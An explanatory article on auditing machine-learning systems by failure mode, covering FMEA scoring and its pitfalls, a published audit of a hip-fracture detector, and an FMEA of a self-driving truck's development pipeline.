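# Auditing deployed machine-learning systems by failure mode

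## How an audit by failure modes works

A machine-learning system is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Such systems now read X-rays, sort job applications, steer trucks and write computer code. An audit systematically checks a system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, using evidence, and reports the findings. In an audit by failure modes, the auditor lists the ways the system can go wrong, from data collection to daily use, and checks for each one whether a control exists and whether it works.

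The method comes from older branches of engineering, where designers start from a specification of what the product must do. Learned systems mostly lack one. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that the training data take the place of a detailed specification of safe behaviour. An auditor therefore cannot check the system against a list of requirements and has to look for failures directly.

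### Errors, failure modes and controls

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output of the system. They also count outputs that are right for a bad reason, because the same flaw will produce wrong outputs later. A failure mode is a pattern of errors that recurs under certain conditions.

If a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into "suspicious" and "harmless" misses one melanoma, that is an error, but if it misses melanomas whenever no surgeon has drawn around the lesion in ink, that is a failure mode. Liu and colleagues describe how a model might learn to diagnose skin cancer from surgical skin markings, which are common in photographs of suspicious lesions, instead of from the lesion itself.

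The cause of this failure mode is that surgeons had already inked most of the melanomas in the training photographs, and the effect is that a patient's treatment starts months late. Burton divides the path from cause to effect into steps. A gap in the training data or a weakness in the model's design leaves the model with an insufficiency, a particular kind of input exposes it, and the model produces an erroneous output. The error becomes a safety failure only if later checks do not compensate for it.

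A control is a measure that acts somewhere along this path. Preventive controls keep the failure from occurring, such as when the developer adds photographs of unmarked melanomas to the training set. Detective controls find the failure after it occurs, such as when a dermatologist reviews the photographs that the classifier labelled harmless. Corrective controls limit the damage, for instance by calling patients back for a second examination.

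### Audit, evaluation and monitoring

People in AI use the word "audit" loosely, often for any test that finds a problem. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a stricter definition from the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes many technical standards: an independent evaluation of whether software and the process behind it conform to the applicable regulations, standards, plans and procedures. Because an audit should be independent, *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be the better word when a product team examines its own product.

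An evaluation measures what a system does. In one evaluation, the skin classifier found 94 per cent of the melanomas in a test set. That result becomes evidence in an audit once somebody has set the share the classifier must find and somebody outside the team has checked how the team arrived at the figure.

In monitoring, the operator continuously watches a running system through error counts, alarms and complaints. The line between monitoring and auditing is not sharp, since Diakopoulos allows for audits that run periodically or even continuously after deployment. A continuous audit still differs from monitoring because it has criteria, some independence from the people who run the system, and findings that go to someone else.

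The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, groups the goals of AI assessments under four verbs: inform, evaluate, communicate and change (CDT, 2025). An audit by failure modes can inform and evaluate by itself, but it does not guarantee that anybody changes what they do. That depends on who receives the findings and what power they have. Diakopoulos makes the same point when he describes audits as information for others to act on.

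### From purpose to retirement

The lifecycle of a learned system starts with its purpose and continues through data, training, testing, integration, deployment, monitoring, change and retirement. Failures can enter at any stage and often become apparent much later. The skin classifier can serve as an example throughout.

A melanoma classifier's purpose may shift after it is built. For example, a developer may design it to help dermatologists with patients referred by a family doctor, and a health service may then offer it to the general public as a phone app, so that most of its users fall outside the intended use. At the data stage, the labels can be wrong. If the developer takes them from referral letters instead of biopsies, some melanomas enter the training set labelled as harmless moles. During training, the model learns to rely on ink marks in the images. Testing can miss a failure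 because a good average over all patients may hide poor results in a small group, such as patients with dark skin. Liu and colleagues call this hidden stratification.

Integration connects the model to the software and routines around it. For example, a hospital's image archive might compress every photograph before passing it on, so that the model receives blurrier pictures than any in its training set. Deployment introduces automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement. A doctor may look less closely after seeing "harmless" on the screen.

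Monitoring fails unnoticed when nobody collects the correct labels. A clinic does not biopsy the moles of patients it sends home, so its statistics omit any melanomas among them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels for live cases can be hard or impossible to obtain, and recommend weaker signals such as adverse-event registers and user feedback. A change can undo earlier work, as when the developer ships an update that raises all the model's scores but the hospital keeps its old cut-off. Retiring a model can also cause failures. If the hospital switches the classifier off but the booking system still requires a score to assign an appointment, new patients stay in the queue.

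### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standard tool for turning such a list into a work plan is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through a system or process part by part and records how each part can fail, why, what effect the failure would have and which controls are in place. The method first appeared in a 1949 American military procedure, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s.

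Hospitals adopted it too, and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's *TG100 Implementation Guide* explains the procedure for radiotherapy clinics in a few pages. The clinic first forms a team from several professions, because the physicist, the nurse and the software engineer each know of different things that go wrong. The team maps the process, picks one step and lists the ways that step can go wrong, which are called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team asks why it would happen and what it would do to the patient, and only then scores it.

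There are three scores. Severity rates how bad the effect is if nobody catches the failure. Occurrence rates how often the failure arises from a given cause, so that two causes of the same failure get separate scores. Detection rates how difficult the failure is to notice in time, and a high score means that people will probably miss it. Their product is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

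For medical AI, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, propose the ten-point scales that the physicists' association had drawn up for radiotherapy. These are some of the ranks:

| Score | Severity | Occurrence (share of cases) | Detection (share of failures that nobody notices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | 0.01% | 0.01% |
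| 2 | Inconvenience | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3 | Inconvenience | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 5 | Limited toxicity, or too low a dose to the tumour | under 0.2% | 2% |
| 8 | Potentially serious toxicity or underdose | under 2% | 15% |
| 10 | Catastrophic | over 5% | over 20% |

A worksheet row for the skin classifier might look like the one below. The scores are invented, and the severity column needs some adapting from radiotherapy to dermatology.

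| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Controls | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels the photograph | Unmarked melanoma gets the label "harmless" | Surgeons had inked most melanomas in the training photographs | Treatment starts months late | None assumed | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 |

On the first pass, the team deliberately scores the process as if it had no safeguards, which explains the entry under "controls". This keeps a familiar but useless check from making the risk look lower than it is. The team then adds controls and scores the process again. If retraining on unmarked lesions lowers occurrence from 5 to 2, the RPN falls to 128. If a dermatologist also rereads every "harmless" photograph and the detection score drops from 8 to 5, the RPN falls to 80. Severity stays at 8 because a melanoma diagnosed late is as dangerous as before. Only a control that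 limits the harm, such as an early second examination, would lower the severity score.

Where does the 5 for occurrence come from? Burton gives the natural estimate, a measured failure rate:

failure rate = (test inputs within the system's intended conditions on which the output breaks a safety requirement) ÷ (all test inputs within those conditions)

Three missed melanomas in 2,000 test photographs is a rate of 0.15 per cent, which scores 5 on the scale. But Burton warns that failures of learned systems are not spread evenly over the possible inputs, so the estimate holds only if the test set resembles the cases the system will be used on. If the 2,000 photographs came from a surgical clinic where lesions are usually marked with ink, and the classifier is then used by family doctors who never mark them, the true rate may be many times higher while the score on the worksheet stays at 5.

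Detection scores are even less reliable. Mercolli and colleagues give the example of a model that finds tumours in hospital scans. They know nothing about its robustness, so they assume the worst and score an unreliable model 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection. The product, 240, is the highest in their worksheet, while a hardware fault in the same system scores 5. Later in the worksheet, where a doctor interprets the scan, faulty AI output gets a detection score of only 2. On their scale, that means doctors overlook one faulty output in 500, which is hard to reconcile with what Liu and colleagues write about automation bias. The example is only meant to show the method, and Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) caution in the paper's preprint, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, that nobody should use its values as a reference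 for a real analysis. Still, it shows how much a reassuring worksheet can depend on one optimistic estimate of human attention.

AAPM's guide accepts such disagreements. Two groups may well produce different analyses, and that is fine because every department is different and there is no perfect score. This seems right for a clinic that wants to improve its own work. It is much less suitable for an audit, because the auditor may have to defend the findings against an organisation that disputes them. An auditor who uses FMEA should record the reasons for each score, because the score cannot be checked without them.

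### The trouble with the risk priority number

A failure with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 3 has an RPN of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. Another failure, with a severity of 3, an occurrence of 5 and a detection score of 5, has an RPN of 3 × 5 × 5 = 75. A team that addresses failures in descending order of RPN will start with the second, even though it is an inconvenience and the first is a catastrophe.

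The arithmetic goes wrong because the scores are ordinal. They show order but not the distance between ranks, and multiplication treats them as quantities. On the scales above, moving from 1 to 2 for either occurrence or detection doubles the RPN, even though the change in occurrence means twice as many failures and the change in detection means twenty times as many that go unnoticed.

Converted back into rates, the scores mean that the catastrophic failure occurs in 0.02 per cent of cases and goes unnoticed in 0.5 per cent of those, or one unnoticed catastrophe per million cases. The minor failure occurs in 0.2 per cent of cases and goes unnoticed in 2 per cent of those, or up to 40 unnoticed inconveniences per million. Because the minor failure scores 75 and the catastrophic one 60, the worksheet ranks 40 inconveniences above one catastrophe. Some teams might accept that trade, but nobody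 was asked to consider it.

Mercolli and colleagues themselves ask in the preprint whether simply multiplying the three scores is meaningful, and they mention problems with how the resulting numbers are distributed. Only 120 different values can occur between 1 and 1,000, and none falls between 900 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues insist that the RPN does not measure safety and that nobody should use it to set thresholds for acceptable risk; they reserve it for ranking risks by urgency. That is sensible advice, but it does not resolve the case of 60 against 75, which is a mistake in the ranking.

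In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with "action priority" tables. The team still gives the three scores, but then looks up the combination in a table that returns high, medium or low. The tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. A catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 2 and 7 has an RPN of 140 and gets a high priority, while a minor one with 3, 5 and 10 has an RPN of 150 and gets a low one. This is an improvement, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The two failures with RPNs of 60 and 75 both get a low priority, because a good detection score can lower the priority even when the outcome would be catastrophic. An overoptimistic detection score can therefore make the priority too low.

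An easier remedy is to sort the worksheet by severity as well as by RPN, which AAPM's guide says teams often do. An auditor who reads both lists will not overlook the catastrophic failure with an RPN of 60.

No method of sorting failures helps with one that nobody listed. According to CSIRO, one drawback of FMEA is that it works from the bottom up and misses complex failures of the whole system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) aims to fill this gap by analysing hazards in the interactions between parts, people and organisations.

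### Controls on paper and in practice

A control can be well designed and still not operate, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. A control is well designed if it would stop the failure when everyone followed it. It operates if people did follow it throughout the period under review. Financial auditors have long made this distinction. Raji and colleagues, who draw on finance among other fields for their approach to AI auditing, describe internal auditors as seeking assurance that a formal governance process exists and that it is working as intended.

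Suppose the hospital requires a dermatologist to review every photograph labeled "harmless" before the patient gets a letter. To judge the design, the auditor reads the procedure and asks who does the review, how much time they have per photograph, and whether they see the classifier's label before forming a view. The auditor can also test the review by mixing in some photographs of confirmed melanomas and counting how many the reviewer finds. That count is also a far better basis for a detection score than the team's opinion.

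Auditors use records to check whether a control operates in practice. The auditor might draw fifty cases from the past six months, compare the time of each review with the time the letter went out, and look at how often the reviewer overruled the classifier. If the log contains 2,000 three-second reviews and no disagreements, the hospital's review rule hardly works as a control. Conversely, an experienced nurse may catch the classifier's mistakes even though no procedure requires it, but that protection stops when she goes on leave.

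Some controls depend less on diligence than others. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, ranks physical and software barriers highest among safeguards and training lowest. A software lock that holds back the letter until the dermatologist has signed would guarantee a review but not a careful one, so the auditor would still want the trial with the hidden melanomas.

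For the model itself, Mercolli and colleagues suggest in the preprint that clinics regularly run their own tests, independently of the vendor, on a fixed set of cases that includes corrupted and deliberately misleading images. Repeating these tests after a software update also shows whether the model's behaviour has changed. A single good result is evidence that the test can find the faults it is meant to find. As evidence that the control operates, a clinic can keep a year of dated results, including a run after every update and a record of what it did about any bad results.

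Privacy regulators look for both kinds of evidence, and their structured audits of AI are the most developed of any regulator's. They check whether an organisation handles personal data as the law requires. Personal data are any information about a living person (the data subject) who can be identified from that information, alone or together with other information. European and British law require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. A DPIA is a documented assessment, made before the processing starts, of its risks to people and the measures against them.

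In the hospital, a photograph filed under a patient's number is personal data and the patient is the data subject. The DPIA might well list the dermatologist's review as the measure against wrong labels. An auditor could then learn from the DPIA how the hospital designed the control, but would still have to ask for the review logs to see how it operates in practice.

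## Audit of a hip-fracture detector

When an elderly person falls and cannot get up, an emergency doctor orders an X-ray of the pelvis to check for a hip fracture, a break at the top of the thigh bone. Up to a tenth of patients with a suspected hip fracture need further scans, mostly because some fractures barely show on an X-ray. Only about a third of those patients turn out to have a fracture. A late diagnosis can mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death.

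In 2017, researchers at the University of Adelaide presented a neural network that finds hip fractures. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues audited it before any hospital used it and reported the results in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system.

The auditors worried that good test results often fail to carry over into hospitals. Oakden-Rayner (2021) gives an earlier example in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that includes the audit. American screening programmes widely adopted an older kind of software for reading mammograms in the 1990s and 2000s after promising tests, but it brought no clinical benefit and may have harmed patients.

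### The detector against the radiologists

The detector scores an X-ray image of one hip and reports a fracture if the score is above a set threshold. The developers trained it on 45,786 hip images taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital between 2005 and 2015, of which 4,861 showed a fracture. For testing, they set aside 4,577 images of other patients, all from the emergency department, 640 of which showed a fracture.

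The team took unusual care over the labels, combining the X-ray reports with later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 585 of the 640 fractures, which makes those labels about as certain as labels can be.

The team drew 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips at random from the test images and showed them to five radiologists. The detector found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, giving it a sensitivity (the share of fractures it finds) of 95.5 per cent and a specificity (the share of unfractured hips it correctly clears) of 99.5 per cent. The best figures among the radiologists were 94.5 and 97.5 per cent, equivalent to two fewer fractures found and four more false alarms.

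The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fractured hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfractured one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. This detector reached 0.994. Radiologists give verdicts instead of scores, so the team fitted a curve through the five radiologists' results and obtained an AUC of 0.969.

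This comparison depends on how doubtful answers are counted. The radiologists could report a definite fracture, rule one out, or call one probable or improbable and ask for more scans. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted only definite fractures as finds, because the detector is meant to spare patients further imaging. But a radiologist who suspects a fracture and orders a scan has hardly missed it. When the team also counted probable fractures as finds, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.958 to 1.000). The detector's AUC of 0.994 lies inside that interval, which weakens the claim that it beats radiologists.

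The case for the detector is stronger where no radiologist is available. Emergency doctors often start treatment before the radiologist's report arrives, and they view the images on ordinary monitors. Under those conditions, three other radiologists reached an AUC of 0.943, and five doctors from other specialties 0.902.

### The same threshold at another hospital

The team had set the threshold at 0.62, where the detector's sensitivity on the development images matched the best human reader's, about 95 per cent. They then ran the unchanged detector on 81 hip images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with fractures.

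The AUC barely changed, at 0.980, but the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Its sensitivity had fallen from 95.5 to 75 per cent, while its specificity was 100 per cent. At that sensitivity, it would miss about 250 of every thousand patients with a broken hip, instead of 45. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford.

The AUC can stay the same while the detector misses a quarter of the fractures, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score at Stanford were a tenth of what it would have been in Adelaide, the fractures would still rank above the healthy hips and the AUC would be the same, but no score would reach the threshold of 0.62. According to the accepted manuscript in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, the team had no reasonable explanation for the result, because they mistakenly expected a model that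 keeps its AUC to also keep a fairly stable sensitivity and specificity.

The drop in scores remains unexplained. Different X-ray equipment is an obvious possible cause, but the Adelaide data did not show which machines or settings the hospital had used, so the team could not compare results by machine.

Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 recovered most of the lost performance. Sensitivity at Stanford was then 97.4 per cent and specificity 87.8 per cent, with five false alarms among 41 unfractured hips. The team picked this value after seeing the answers, so the result shows that a usable threshold exists at Stanford but not that 0.0001 is the right one. The estimates are also rough because there were only 40 fractures. A measured sensitivity of 75 per cent is compatible with a true value between about 59 and 87 per cent, although even the top of that range is well below the Adelaide result.

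### SMACTR and its medical version

The audit followed SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues published this procedure in 2020 for internal audits that check whether a company followed its own principles in developing a product. Liu and colleagues adapted it for medicine and used the hip detector as their example.

In the original scoping stage, auditors read the product requirements and the company's AI principles and review the ethics and social impact of the planned use. Liu and colleagues consider the aims of medical AI largely settled, so they narrow scoping to intended use and intended impact. The hip detector's intended use is to find fractures of the upper thigh bone at a point in care where a positive result leads to admission under an orthopaedic team. Its intended impact includes faster surgery and fewer unnecessary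 scans. The auditor also names any outcomes so severe that they must never occur, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

In the mapping stage described by Raji and colleagues, the auditors identify and interview the people involved and begin the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The medical version adds a map of the clinical work around the system. The map shows what could go wrong before an image reaches the model, what a wrong answer would lead to, and which existing checks might catch it.

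Artifact collection means gathering the documents and materials for the tests. The original list includes model cards and datasheets, the standard descriptions of a model and a dataset. Liu and colleagues add the FMEA documents, earlier evaluations and, where possible, the model itself. They give the complete training data a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on its training images and still do badly in a hospital. The hip auditor had the model, the test images and the design documents. Outside auditors rarely get that much, but Liu and colleagues think that submitting new cases and reading the model's outputs provides most of the benefit.

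In the original procedure, testing consists of a document review, adversarial tests and a chart of ethical risks. In the medical version, it consists of exploratory error analysis, subgroup testing and adversarial testing. In the original reflection stage, the auditors draw up a repair plan and a summary report before the decision whether to launch. The medical version ends with measures against each risk and a plan for the next audit.

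The biggest change is that Liu and colleagues split the work between those who can alter the model and those who can only alter how they use it:

| Stage | Developer | User, such as a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use and anticipates its impact | Checks the intended use against its own plans and defines the impact it wants |
| Mapping | Lists known risks, including those from unpublished evidence and the training data | Lists published risks and maps the clinical work around the system |
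| Artifact collection | Describes the training and test data | Describes the data from daily use |
| Testing | Analyses errors and subgroups, runs adversarial tests | Does the same, with adversarial tests if possible |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, moves the threshold or changes the intended use | Adds human oversight, limits the use or withdraws the system |

This division matters for Stanford's problem because a hospital can measure the detector's sensitivity on its own patients, but it needs the developer's help to change the threshold if it is built into the product.

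### Scoring the risks without a detection score

The hip audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 1 meant a minor failure with no injury and no need to intervene, and 4 meant a catastrophic failure that could injure or kill a patient and destroy trust in the system. An occurrence of 1 meant at most once in six months, and 4 meant several times a day.

The auditor left out the third usual score, for how difficult a failure is to detect. Hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures in the existing workflow, so nearly every row would have received the same score. Multiplying every row by the same number does not change the ranking, so the omission did no harm on the first pass. But if the hospital later introduces a second reading of every X-ray, staff will catch more failures in time, and the worksheet will not show the improvement without a detection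 score.

The occurrence scale is also coarse. The Adelaide data contain about 5,500 images of fractured hips from eleven years, or roughly 500 a year. The detector would miss 22 fractures a year at a miss rate of 4.5 per cent, and 125 at Stanford's rate of 25 per cent. Both figures fall between one every six months and several a day, so both would score 2 or 3. A more than fivefold rise in missed fractures, which made the system unusable, would therefore raise the occurrence score by at most one point.

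### Reading the errors one by one

In exploratory error analysis, an expert reviews every case the system got wrong and looks for something the cases have in common. The detector made ten errors on the 400 images, nine missed fractures and one false alarm. The study's lead author, a radiologist, reviewed all ten and noticed that hips with abnormal bone appeared repeatedly. Some of these patients had Paget's disease, in which the body rebuilds bone in a disorderly way, and others had a badly deformed head of the thigh bone.

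The errors alone cannot give an error rate, because the detector may have handled many similar hips correctly. So the auditor went back through all 400 images and labelled every hip with such abnormalities. There were six, and the detector had got three wrong, an error rate of 50 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the whole set.

The review also found that the detector had missed a fracture in which the broken parts had moved visibly out of place, an error no radiologist would expect. To find out why, the auditor looked at saliency maps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image contributed most to the output. The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists also check because a fracture usually breaks it. In the missed case, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the displaced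 pieces happened to form a plausible curve on the inner side. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the detector may have classified the hip as intact because of this false Shenton's line, but add that they can conclude little from a single error.

The caution is justified. Oakden-Rayner's thesis also includes an article, written with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam, which argues that saliency maps can show how a model generally behaves but rarely explain an individual decision. Even untrained networks can produce maps that look reassuring. The better evidence is therefore that, across many images, the maps almost never highlighted the outer edge of the bone, even where it was plainly broken. The false-curve explanation is a good guess but needs testing.

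The error analysis covered only the ten errors from the comparison with the radiologists, but the auditor could have examined many more. On the full set of 4,577 emergency images, the detector had a sensitivity of 94.5 per cent and a specificity of 99.1 per cent, or about 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms. The other 60 or so errors came from the same hospital, with equally reliable labels, and reading them would have taken one radiologist perhaps a day.

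### Testing by subgroup

Subgroup testing checks for hidden stratification by measuring performance separately for different kinds of patient or case. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in patients without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it performed worst on those who still needed a diagnosis.

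The procedure starts with the characteristics that most medical studies record anyway, such as age and sex. The auditor then adds groups that matter for the particular task, guided by the FMEA, and often has to label them by hand. For the hip detector, a radiologist drew up a list of fracture types in advance and sorted the 200 fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved. These are some of the results:

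| Group | Detector's AUC | Radiologists' AUC | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.994 | 0.969 | 400 |
| Patients over 80 | 0.988 | 0.967 | 225 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 1.000 | 0.946 | 74 |
| Moderately displaced fractures | 1.000 | 0.990 | 56 |
| Mildly displaced fractures | 0.998 | 0.969 | 61 |
| Subtle fractures | 0.964 | 0.982 | 9 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw no obviously aberrant behaviour in these figures. The detector did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. The result for subtle fractures deserves more attention than the researchers gave it, because this was the only group in which the detector did worse than the radiologists, and these are the fractures for which doctors most need help. The group had only nine images, so the difference may well be due to chance.

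The table also doesn't show that the detector missed an obvious fracture. The AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures is 1.000 because AUC counts a fracture as a success if it scores higher than the healthy hips, even when its score is below the 0.62 threshold. The Stanford results had the same problem. An auditor who wants to know how many fractures a hospital would miss should report each group's sensitivity at the actual threshold alongside the AUC.

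Liu and colleagues insist that subgroup results can point to possible problems but cannot confirm them. One reason is that the groups are small. Three errors in six hips, for example, are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Another is the number of comparisons. The hip audit reported 15 subgroups. If the team had tested each at the usual 5 per cent level, and the groups were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been about 54 per cent. This was one of the team's reasons for running no significance tests on the subgroups.

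Another problem is that the auditor singled out the six abnormal hips after seeing the errors. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 images, the chance of three or more landing in a given group of six would be less than 1 in 4,000, but that figure only holds for a group chosen in advance. Ten X-rays have many features in common, and someone who searches for a pattern will usually find one. The pattern needs to be tested on images that weren't used to find it. The remaining 4,177 emergency images would have worked well. If abnormal bone is as common there as in the 400, about 60 of them would show it.

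The hospital data did not include patients' race or ethnicity, so the team could not check whether the detector works equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

### Adversarial testing

In an adversarial test, the auditor changes the input to see what makes the system fail. Hospitals control their images fairly tightly, so the test is meant to try out bad conditions safely more than to imitate an attacker. Liu and colleagues cite tests by DeGrave and colleagues of a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Those tests showed that the position of the patient's shoulders and the small letters marking the left and right side of the film could mislead the model.

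The hip audit's published methods include error analysis and subgroup tests but no adversarial test. This is a gap, because adversarial tests could have helped investigate both of the audit's open questions. To test the false Shenton's line idea, the auditor could have edited X-rays of displaced fractures so that the inner curve looked intact or broken, and checked how the score changed. To investigate the drop at Stanford, the auditor could have altered the contrast and sharpness of the Adelaide images until they resembled Stanford's. Such tests are usually hindered by lack of access to the model, but the auditor had access.

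### From findings to controls

For each of its main findings, the audit led to a measure or at least a proposal:

| Finding | Evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The Adelaide threshold misses too many fractures elsewhere | 10 of 40 missed at Stanford | Set a new threshold at each hospital before use |
| Errors cluster in abnormal bone | 3 errors in 6 hips | Monitor such cases and exclude them from the intended use if the problem is confirmed |
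| The detector can miss an obvious fracture | 1 case | Plan with the clinical teams how the detector will affect patient care |
| The detector cannot judge hips with metal implants | Known from the design | Software recognises these images and withholds them |

The only control the team had already built excludes hips with implants. It removed 18,981 of the 69,344 hips in the Adelaide data, more than a quarter, and 65 of the 146 sampled hips at Stanford. Doctors at a hospital that buys the detector will still need to read all of the excluded images.

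Excluding patients with abnormal bone would affect far fewer people but is harder. Metal is easy to recognise on an X-ray, but Paget's disease often causes no symptoms, and many patients learn of it only through an X-ray taken for another reason. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exclusion works only if staff can identify the group before the system sees the image. They also warn that excluding patients may create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care.

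The natural safeguard against missing an obvious fracture is a doctor who looks at the X-ray. Almost any doctor would notice bone that far out of place, provided they do not skip the image because the detector reported no fracture. Talks with the clinical teams can settle who looks and when, but they only prepare the safeguard and do not stop errors themselves.

The threshold needs checking after launch too. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a hard stop, a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately takes the system out of use. Suppose a hospital decides to stop if the detector misses four or more of the first 20 confirmed fractures. If the detector's sensitivity is 95.5 per cent, this rule would wrongly stop it about once in a hundred times. At Stanford's 75 per cent, the rule would correctly stop it about three times in four. A hospital with 500 fractures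 a year would see 20 in about two weeks. Confirmation takes longer but usually happens, because most patients with a broken hip have surgery.

### Limits of the audit

The detector had not been used in patient care, so the audit could examine only the design of these controls. Nobody knows whether doctors would trust the detector too much or how they would act on a warning. The readers in the study had neither the patient's history nor the detector's advice, but doctors in a hospital would have both. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned a randomised trial as the next step, and Oakden-Rayner states that such an audit cannot replace one.

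The audit was not independent either. Five of its seven authors had also written the 2017 paper that introduced the detector. William Gale, who built the model, also ran it on the test images and produced the saliency maps. The lead author defined the fracture types, read the errors and was a senior author of the medical audit procedure. To its credit, the team published findings that make its own product look bad. But it also chose what to examine, and an outsider might have insisted on reading the 60 unread errors or on a larger sample from Stanford.

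The risk scores also depend on the team that assigns them, and Liu and colleagues warn that FMEA results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. The hip audit's full FMEA is in a published supplement, so a second team could score the same failures without seeing the first team's scores. A hospital could then examine the risks the two teams scored differently before relying on the ranking.

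## Failure modes along the development pipeline of a self-driving truck

The hip audit began after the detector was finished, when nobody could tell from the data which X-ray machines had taken the images. A team that examines each stage during development can still fill such a gap in the data.

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the development of a machine-learning (ML) model. Torc Robotics, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, worked out the method with an engineer from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. The paper also provides a free template, a worksheet with typical failures and countermeasures already filled in.

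### Development as a production process

Car makers use FMEA in two main forms. A design FMEA lists ways the parts of a product can fail, such as "brake hose bursts". A process FMEA lists ways the steps of making the product can go wrong, such as "worker leaves the hose clamp loose". Schmitt and colleagues chose the process form, treating the development pipeline as the manufacturing process and the model as the product.

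One reason is that a neural network consists of millions of numbers, and nobody knows what most of them do. But an engineer can list the steps that produced those numbers and check each one.

The process view can also improve diagnosis. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), a panellist warned against answering every perception failure with better training data. The images may have been fine, but the people who labelled them may have repeatedly made the same mistake, in which case adding more images with that mistake would not help.

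The presenters assumed that a good process yields a good model. That holds better for brakes than for neural networks, because a factory can measure every finished brake against a drawing, and there is no such drawing for a neural network. The hip detector, for example, failed at Stanford despite its carefully checked labels. Schmitt and colleagues see their method as one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough.

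### The eleven steps

The template has the usual FMEA columns. Schmitt and colleagues filled in the pipeline step, failure mode, cause and control, and left the user to fill in the three scores and the effect on the vehicle. An effect can be specific, as in the FMEA in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), where a car reads a 60 km/h sign as 120 and speeds.

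The table gives one shortened entry for each step. The effects on the truck are illustrations and do not come from the template.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Possible effect on the truck | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Incomplete training data | The request leaves out a situation | Does not recognise a person crouching by the road | Define the problem clearly |
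| 2. Collect data | Outdated training data | Collection takes too long | Loses the lane edge in snow after training on summer images | Set limits on season, place, time of day and weather |
| 3. Ingest data | Camera and laser data do not match | Sensor clocks disagree | Places a braking car metres from its true position | Time-stamp and synchronise the data |
| 4. Validate data | Model learns from distorted images | Dirt on a lens | Brakes for a smudge | Compare readings with a clean baseline |
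| 5. Preprocess data | Distorted relationships in the data | Wrong scaling | Misjudges the distance to the car ahead | Automate feature engineering |
| 6. Train model | Model memorises its examples (overfitting) | Poor training | Misses vehicles on unfamiliar roads | Cross-validation |
| 7. Tune model | Tuned model does not generalise | No proper evaluation | Sees well by day and badly at night | Use a separate validation set |
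| 8. Analyse model | Incomplete picture of performance | Reliance on one metric | Misses motorcycles despite a good average | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Model runs too slowly | Too little memory or computing power | Brakes late | Automate integration and deployment |
| 10. Validate model | False confidence | Test data derived from other data in the project | Fails in conditions the tests never covered | Collect an independent test set |
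| 11. Analyse model feedback | Unnoticed decline in performance | No feedback from the road | Misses a new kind of vehicle | Feedback loops, drift monitoring, safety indicators |

Deployment comes before validation because engineers develop the model on cloud computers with almost unlimited memory and then have to reshape it for the truck's processor. According to Torc, the result is effectively a new model, so the team must check again that it solves the original problem before any truck uses it on the road.

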